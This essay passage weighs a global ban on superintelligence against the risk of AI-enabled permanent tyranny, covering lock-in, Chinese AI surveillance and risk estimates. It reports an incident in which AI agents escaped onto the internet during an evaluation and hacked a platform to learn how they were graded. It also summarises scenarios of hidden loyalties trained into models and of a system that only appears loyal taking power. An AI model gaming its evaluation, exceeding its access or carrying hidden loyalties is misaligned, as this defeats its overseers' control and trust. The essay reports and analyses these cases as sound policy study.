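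The information problem caused one of the worst disasters in history, but it did not remove Mao. He gave up some control of economic policy for a few years, then launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out that false information is a danger to some dictators, because rulers surrounded by "yes men" lose touch with the public and make mistakes. In their data, protests removed a fifth of long-serving personal dictators. But false information is a less reliable check on dictators than death, and it would be weaker still without foreign rivals.

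### What much more advanced AI would add

Dictators have long tried to put off the succession problem by prolonging their lives. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* mentions Chinese emperors drinking supposed elixirs of immortality and Kim Il Sung receiving blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink. Advanced AI might let a dictator's aims continue after his death.

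Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do at least what human workers can. They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military power supported an institution at the start, AGI would allow it to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is technically feasible and do not predict that it will happen.

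They first argue that AI could preserve a dictator's goals. A dictator can leave a constitution or a book of sayings, but successors decide what it means. Deng's party kept Mao's portrait in Tiananmen Square while abandoning his economic policies. An AI system could store the dictator's aims in far more detail than a constitution, and apply them to situations the dictator never imagined. Officials could also consult a stored copy of the original system whenever they disagreed about what the dictator would have wanted.

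The stored copy must not change, and computers are good at preventing changes. Suppose the system takes up ten trillion bits, each with a one-in-a-million chance of flipping by accident in any year. Once a year, a computer compares several copies and corrects each bit by majority vote. With three copies, about 30 bits a year would still end up wrong. With five, about one bit would end up wrong every 10,000 years, and with seven, about one every three billion years. These odds assume that accidents affect each copy independently, so the copies would need to be far apart. Somebody or something would also have to keep making new hardware.

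Finally, the regime needs enforcers. Stalin and Mao needed millions of people to guard prisoners, collect grain and inform on neighbours, and any of them could hesitate or defect, as the security forces did in Leipzig in 1989. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the main thing long-serving dictators who died in office had in common was an elite that agreed about using repression. AGI could run the police, the army and the factories without such agreement, and its copies could monitor one another for changes in their goals.

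All of this assumes that the regime can make AI obey reliably. A dictator who handed the army to a system that only appeared loyal might lose power to it, which is close to the danger that supporters of a ban fear most. Solving the alignment problem would therefore remove one obstacle to permanent tyranny.

80,000 Hours says past totalitarian regimes ended because of external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem. It thinks AI could overcome all three by giving one state military dominance, detecting resistance early and pursuing a ruler's goals after the ruler's death. It thinks nothing else is likely to overcome them for thousands of years, so it concludes that "most — possibly all — plausible routes" to stable totalitarianism use advanced AI.

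That conclusion is persuasive for a tyranny lasting thousands of years, but less so for one lasting two or three centuries. Caplan's scenario needed only a world government, loyalty tests and perhaps longer-lived dictators. 80,000 Hours itself worried in an older version of its article that better lie detection would help a regime reject anyone who was not a true believer. Researchers might develop these tests even if AI stopped improving, although AI would probably speed up the work.

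### What China already does with AI

A ban that actually bound the governments enforcing it would prevent a dictator from acquiring AGI. But the MIRI draft would only freeze AI at roughly its present level, and China's police and censors already use AI extensively.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched reports of unrest in China with local governments' purchases of facial recognition, and found that local police bought more of it after protests. To test whether the technology worked, they used the fact that more people protest on fine days. Fine weather set off less unrest in places where the police had already bought more of the technology. Companies that won police contracts also later developed more new software, including products for private customers, so repression and innovation helped each other.

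The study measures local unrest, much of which is about wages, land or pollution, so it does not show that cameras would save the Communist Party in a national crisis. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite one of the world's densest camera networks, and the government abandoned its main Covid restrictions within weeks. Police then used phone data and other surveillance to find some of the protesters.

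Better information about opponents can also make a government treat everyone else worse. Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that a dictator who can identify his enemies has less need to win general goodwill, for example by spending on public services. Xu found that after Chinese counties adopted a digital surveillance system called the Golden Shield, local governments arrested more activists and spent less on public goods.

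Language models let censors filter posts by meaning. Older censorship software mostly searched for listed words, whereas a language model can recognise a political joke that contains none of them. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a model meant to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. The leak did not reveal who had built the system or how well it worked.

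OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned an account apparently linked to the Chinese government. The user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to flag Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had built the system. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, described a wider effort to use AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons, and to develop models that understand minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan.

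Cost no longer does much to limit a government's ability to read what its people write. If a billion people each wrote 5,000 words a day, they would produce about 7 trillion tokens, the pieces of words that language models read. Some small models cost about $0.10 per million tokens in 2025, so reading everything once would cost about $700,000 a day, or $260 million a year. One estimate put China's spending on domestic security in 2017 at nearly $200 billion. East Germany's secret police needed people to open letters and listen to telephone calls, and could cover only part of the population.

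### Knowing the subjects without knowing the truth

Existing AI therefore helps with the half of the information problem that concerns ordinary people. A ruler can use it to find out who is complaining, whom they talk to and where they are. It helps less when people hide their opinions. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression spoils the data an AI system learns from, because frightened people censor themselves. The system then has few honest examples of discontent and may fail to detect it when detection matters most.

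Satellites and present AI make some checks on officials easier, though other checks are harder. With satellite images, Mao could have compared the reported harvests with the fields. Luis Martínez made a similar check in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), comparing countries' official growth figures with their brightness at night as seen from space. He estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. Present AI could extend such checks to thousands of local reports a day, which might have exposed the false harvest figures of 1958 within weeks.

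A ruler must still want to know the truth. Peng told Mao part of it and lost his job. The official who runs the satellite programme and the engineers who train a dictator's AI adviser may fear the same. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much, but its customers could complain safely, which a dictator's engineers might not be able to do.

Censorship adds another distortion. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) tested several models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer about a third of them, while American models refused very few. A government can keep an uncensored model for its leaders, but somebody then has to decide which of them may use it.

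### Why existing AI does not replace an heir

A Chinese research institute linked to the internet regulator has built a chatbot trained on Xi Jinping's political philosophy. Existing AI models could imitate a dead dictator fairly well and predict what he would have thought of a new law. But officials would follow the model only as long as powerful people wanted to obey it. A new leader could quickly retrain it, just as the Communist Party reinterpreted Mao under Deng.

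Surveillance can help a ruler find disloyal colleagues. In 2022 an institute in Hefei announced software that used party members' faces and brain waves to judge their reactions to political lessons, then deleted the announcement. Even if such a test worked, whoever ran it would know everyone's secrets and could fail his own rivals, which would make him the obvious threat to the ruler. Beria's colleagues had him shot in large part because he controlled the secret police.

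The models of late 2026 can work in large teams of agents, with little supervision, on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A regime could use them to replace many censors, clerks and auditors, who might otherwise leak documents or deliberately work slowly. The models could not yet replace the soldiers, prison guards, electricians and chip makers that a government needs. They also make mistakes and sometimes ignore instructions, so people have to watch them. All these people will grow old and need successors, who may have different ideas.

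The MIRI draft would do little to prevent these uses. Its inspectors would look for forbidden training, and a police force that ran an existing model on a registered cluster would break no rule. The police could also adapt the model by training it further on their own files. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (adjustable value) for each token the model reads. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of police files would therefore take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than half of one per cent of the draft's limit for further training. Negotiators could forbid using registered clusters for mass surveillance, but China would be very unlikely to sign such a clause, and the United States might not either.

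Frozen AI could make a tyranny better informed about its subjects and cheaper to run, perhaps for generations, but the ruler would still die and people would still choose what came next. Those limits hold only if the freeze applies to the rulers too. Someone who took control of both founding governments could lift the ban for one secret project and keep it in force for everyone else. The registers and inspectors would then protect that project from competitors while it built the AI that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

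## How likely is lasting tyranny, compared with the AI risk a ban would prevent?

A worldwide ban on ASI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make a lasting tyranny more likely. Anyone deciding whether to support a ban needs at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is. Only a handful of people have estimated the chance of lasting tyranny. Many more have guessed the chance that AI will destroy humanity, and their answers range from almost zero to almost certain.

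### Guesses about tyranny

In 2008, Caplan published an estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours quotes a passage in which he also said how his estimate would change if he knew more about the future.

| What Caplan supposes about the next thousand years | His chance of a thousand-year world tyranny |
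|---|---:|
| Nothing in particular | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic tests for personality become cheap and accurate, and people remain free to decide how to reproduce | 3% |
| The same tests exist, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

The number of countries affects Caplan's estimates of lasting tyranny far more than genetic testing does. On his figures, a ban is dangerous mainly if it leads countries to merge. Compared with a world that keeps all its countries, a ban would have to raise the chance of a single world state by about 20 percentage points to add five points to the risk of lasting tyranny.

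80,000 Hours estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at 0.3 per cent. It multiplies three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that new technology, particularly AI, will make it possible for a ruler to become permanently entrenched, a 25 per cent chance that somebody will try if it is possible, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. The last number is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. If the first two numbers were each 50 per cent and the last were 20 per cent, the estimate would be 5 per cent.

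The 80,000 Hours article's estimate has risen roughly ninetyfold. David Althaus, who has written about the danger of malevolent leaders, remarked that the article put the chance at about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours says it revised the article after readers' comments. Althaus thought it considerably more likely that a totalitarian regime would control some substantial part of humanity's future, which is a weaker outcome than controlling all of it.

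Caplan's 5 per cent, if spread evenly over ten centuries, is about half a per cent per century, which is close to 80,000 Hours' figure. But 80,000 Hours had read Caplan, so the two estimates are hardly independent. Somin guessed, more loosely, that even if a world government already existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent.

All these figures describe the total danger, or the danger once a world government exists. To judge a ban, people need to know how much it would add to that danger, and none of the three estimated that.

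### Guesses about AI

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). A colleague had resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

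*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said 10 to 20 per cent in August 2026. Elon Musk has said about 20 per cent, Dario Amodei 10 to 25 per cent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.99 per cent. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

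Some of these people are predicting different events. Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years. Amodei meant something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which people might survive. Scribner points out that "doom" can also mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The same person could reasonably put the chance of one of these at 20 per cent and another at 3 per cent.

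The surveys have the same problem. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, the 38 per cent who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome were assuming that AI already outperformed people at everything. Scribner reproduces some results from a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, who asked experts about the years 2025 to 2030. If developers carried on as they were, the experts saw a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities and a 12.8 per cent chance of it from false information. Few people expect false information to kill everyone by 2030, so "catastrophic" must include much smaller disasters. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced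 AI. People can support that policy without expecting extinction.

Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling". Nobody can calculate it from past cases, because no known civilisation has built ASI. Many of the people who give high numbers chose their careers because they were worried about AI, and some who give low ones make money from it. The guesses about tyranny are no better, and far fewer people have made them. A 10 per cent chance of extinction is about thirty times 80,000 Hours' figure for tyranny, but one of those figures has already changed ninetyfold, so the gap is weak evidence that extinction is the likelier outcome.

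### The comparison as a formula

Even with poor numbers, it is possible to work out what somebody would have to believe to oppose a ban. On these two risks alone, a ban is the better choice if

**fall in the chance of AI catastrophe × how bad it is > rise in the chance of lasting tyranny × how bad it is**

Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a ban would halve that chance, and lasting tyranny would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe. The ban would then do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of lasting tyranny by more than five percentage points. Five points is sixteen times 80,000 Hours' estimate of the total risk of lasting tyranny over a century.

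The table repeats the calculation with other inputs. All of them are illustrative.

| AI risk without a ban | Effect of the ban on AI risk | Tyranny compared with AI catastrophe | The ban loses if it adds more than |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 10% | Halves it | Equally bad | 5 points |
| 90% | Halves it | Equally bad | 45 points |
| 1% | Halves it | Equally bad | 0.5 points |
| 10% | Delays ASI while research cuts the risk to 8% | Equally bad | 2 points |
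| 10% | Delays ASI without any progress on safety | Equally bad | 0 points |
| 10% | Halves it | Ten times worse | 0.5 points |
| 1% | Halves it | Ten times worse | 0.05 points |

Yudkowsky and Soares expect ASI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, so for them the 90 per cent row is too optimistic. No published estimate of lasting tyranny comes near 45 points. At the other extreme, Caplan wrote in his 2008 Econlib post that it wasn't clear AI was a greater threat to his readers' lives than air travel. A reader replied that death from AI was orders of magnitude more likely than death in a plane crash. If Caplan was right, almost any increase in the risk of tyranny would be too much to accept for a ban. His warning about world government therefore depended on his belief that the AI risk was small, as well as on his 5 per cent estimate for lasting tyranny.

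If the AI risk is 1 per cent, the margin is half a percentage point, which is not much larger than 80,000 Hours' estimate of the total risk of tyranny. The answer then depends on small differences between guesses that nobody can make reliably.

A ban that only delays ASI reduces the eventual risk to the extent that people learn how to make ASI safer in the meantime. If they learn nothing about safety, everybody gets more years before the danger arrives, but the danger is just as great. It could be greater if chips and training methods had improved during the ban and governments rushed to use them.

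Whether tyranny could be ten times worse than extinction depends on what life under it would be like. If a good long future scores 100 and extinction scores 0, a world tyranny in which life was grim but still slightly worth living might score 10. That would be a loss of 90 points, compared with 100 for extinction. Tyranny would be worse than extinction only if life under it were, on the whole, worse than no life at all. To be ten times worse, it would have to score minus 900. A regime that tortured vast numbers of people for thousands of years might score that low. A worldwide regime like North Korea's probably would not, since most North Koreans presumably want to go on living.

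80,000 Hours says that stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse, and that it doesn't know how to weigh the danger of powerful global institutions against the dangers they are meant to prevent. The formula doesn't settle that comparison either, and it leaves out wars over enforcement, the medicines and wealth that a ban would postpone, and abuses that fall short of lasting tyranny.

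### A ban might make tyranny less likely

Scher and colleagues think a ban would make lasting tyranny less likely, contrary to the assumption behind the calculations so far. They admit that governments could misuse several parts of their plan, including the central data centres, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they argue that the present race is more dangerous. They say a private company will probably build ASI, with little public oversight and perhaps with government help. If the ASI obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

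*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes how a few people could use such control. AI that could do the jobs of soldiers and officials would replace people who can now refuse to take part in a coup. A president could replace much of the army with machines under the president's personal control. The head of an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into a model that the armed forces later bought, and that model could pass on the loyalty when it helped train its successors. A small group could also keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, hack opponents and design weapons.

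Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits to look for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the strongest systems so that no group has them alone. These measures don't require a ban, so somebody who fears coups more than extinction could prefer them to one, if governments and companies would adopt them in time.

A working ban would reduce the first of 80,000 Hours' three numbers, the 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible. If the ban cut it to 5 per cent, the overall chance of lasting tyranny would fall from about 0.31 per cent to 0.06 per cent. The ban would then make lasting tyranny more likely only if the authority itself added more than a quarter of a percentage point of risk.

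Critics reasonably reply that a ban is certain to create a coercive body from its first day, while the concentration of power it is meant to prevent may never happen. ASI may be much harder to build than its developers expect. Several companies and countries may also build it at about the same time, so that none can dominate the others. Caplan doubted that a leading nation could keep an AI monopoly for long. And an ASI that obeys no one might kill everyone, but it wouldn't make anyone a dictator.

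However, although a ban authority is certain to exist under a ban, it is not certain to become a tyranny. Suppose that without a ban there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody gets an ASI that obeys them, and a 5 per cent chance that they then impose a lasting tyranny, for a total risk of 2 per cent. If the authority stops ASI and has only a 1 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny itself, the ban halves the risk of lasting tyranny. If that chance is 3 per cent, the ban increases the risk. These numbers are invented too, but the real disagreement is over whether a body that polices chips and research is more or less likely to impose a lasting tyranny than a few people with obedient superintelligence.

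I think Scher and colleagues have the stronger argument if the ban works, because a captured inspectorate without ASI would still need huge numbers of people to obey it. Their argument is weaker if the ban fails, because the world could then end up with both a coercive inspectorate and ASI, perhaps controlled by the same people.

Scher and colleagues also point out that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents are only partly reassuring, because a ban would add to the powers governments already have. Scher and colleagues suggest that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would limit abuse. Their draft includes some of these safeguards, but no court or outside audit. According to 80,000 Hours, the world is slightly less democratic than it was twenty years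 ago. That makes this a bad time both to give governments new powers and to let them or their favoured companies race towards ASI.

### Which outcome could people recover from?

Extinction is permanent, but a tyranny without ASI could still collapse whenever its leader changed. If each change of leader carried the 6 per cent risk of collapse found in dictatorships with strong institutions, and leaders changed every 25 years, the tyranny would have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. A ban would then have to raise the chance that a world tyranny arises by about 60 percentage points to raise the chance of a thousand-year tyranny by five points.

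That calculation may favour the ban too much, since a world government without rivals might collapse less often. If the chance of collapse were 2 per cent each time, about 45 per cent of such regimes would last a thousand years, and the ban would need to raise the chance of world tyranny by only about 11 percentage points to cancel its benefit.

A shorter tyranny could also be appalling. A world government that killed as large a share of its people as the Khmer Rouge did would kill about two billion. The comparison should count such an outcome as a catastrophe of its own, even though the survivors' descendants might eventually live in freedom.

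The rulers might also build ASI themselves. Advanced AI is the most likely way to make their rule permanent, so they would have a strong reason to develop it in secret. They would then be taking the risk the ban was supposed to prevent, because their AI might be no easier to control than anyone else's and could kill them along with their subjects.

Some AI catastrophes would be recoverable as well. A cyberattack that shut down power grids for months could kill millions without ending civilisation. Comparing every AI disaster with only permanent tyranny would unfairly favour the ban. The clearest reason for a ban is to prevent extinction and the irreversible loss of control that Christiano fears.

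Another advantage of delay is that, if the institutions work properly, governments that ban ASI can still permit it later, whereas nobody can undo the creation of an ASI that has escaped control. Delay loses this advantage if the ban can't be lifted.

### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom considers the question from the standpoint of people alive now, most of whom will die of disease or old age if nobody builds superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could eventually prevent most of those deaths.

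In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them an average of about 1,400 years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance of failure, so any risk below about 97 per cent is acceptable. If successful AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent.

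Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the starting risk is very high and research is slow. It is longest when research moves at an intermediate pace, because rapid progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly pointless. He also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so in many versions of the model the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. Waiting becomes more attractive if people care less about the distant future, if they dislike gambling with their lives, or if medicine finds a way to slow ageing without superintelligence.

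The basic model overstates how many people would die during a delay. It gives everyone a 1 in 40 (2.5 per cent) chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's population. The difference matters for short delays. Suppose the risk from AI is 10 per cent today. If 2.5 per cent of people die during a year's wait, waiting saves lives only if research cuts the AI risk to below about 7.7 per cent. At the real death rate, cutting it to about 9.3 per cent would be enough. This simplified calculation ignores discounting, but it suggests that the best delays could be longer than those in Bostrom's tables.

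Häggström makes more basic objections. He is dismayed that Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to make people care about distant generations, leaves them out of this calculation. Bostrom says he has left that analysis for later, but Häggström thinks he is still responsible for what he chose to publish first. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want what the model assumes. He expects that most would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030.

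Counting future generations changes the result a great deal. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile, in theory, if they made extinction less likely and if future people counted. Anyone who gives future people serious weight should accept a much longer pause than his new model allows. Others may care mainly about people alive today, particularly those who are old or ill and can't wait.

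Bostrom lists lasting tyranny among the ways a pause could backfire, but leaves it out of his calculations. His model includes a harm from the ban, the loss of lives that earlier superintelligence might have saved, but no estimate of how likely tyranny is.

### Those who reject the choice

Some researchers think an AI catastrophe and a powerful ban authority are not the only options. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe advanced AI as transformative but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. They want a wide range of defences, of which aligning the AI itself is only one. They say the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and that it must become central. Better computer security and faster detection of new diseases, for example, would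 increase resilience.

Narayanan and Kapoor had explained the reasoning behind this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming separate species with their own aims. If AI is normal in this sense, they argued, drastic measures to stop a superintelligence could do a lot of damage for no benefit.

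That view was tested in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that the AI safety community has largely seen such incidents as a crisis for alignment, and they place their own position somewhere between that community's and that of cybersecurity experts. The incident shows that AI agents can work together in ways their developers did not intend, but not that better security would fail to stop them.

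The alternative to a ban need not be an uncontrolled race, because governments could build resilience instead. Suppose that good defences would reduce a 10 per cent risk of AI catastrophe to 6 per cent, and a ban would reduce it to 5 per cent. The ban would then lower the risk by only one percentage point more than the defences, and it would be the worse choice if it raised the risk of lasting tyranny by more than one point. Stronger defences also don't need a world authority, and each government can start building them without anyone else's agreement.

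Scher and colleagues reply that defence will not be enough. Some weapons cost much less to use than to stop, and biological weapons may be among them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might have better AI for a few years before everyone had repaired their systems. ASI could also invent weapons or methods of manipulation, and Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one would be too dangerous to defend against.

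This reply is convincing if somebody builds an ASI far more capable than every human institution, because the ASI could look for a weakness the defenders had missed. It is much less convincing if smaller dangers arrive over years and give people time to adapt. So the disagreement about resilience is largely about how suddenly AI will improve and how much real power its abilities will bring.

80,000 Hours discusses a proposal by the technologist Vitalik Buterin to speed up inventions that protect people more than they help attackers, such as encryption and better protective equipment against disease. Encryption would help dissidents hide from a tyrant, but it would also help a laboratory hide illegal AI research from inspectors. So the more a society uses encryption to protect itself against a captured ban authority, the harder it would be for an honest one to enforce the ban.
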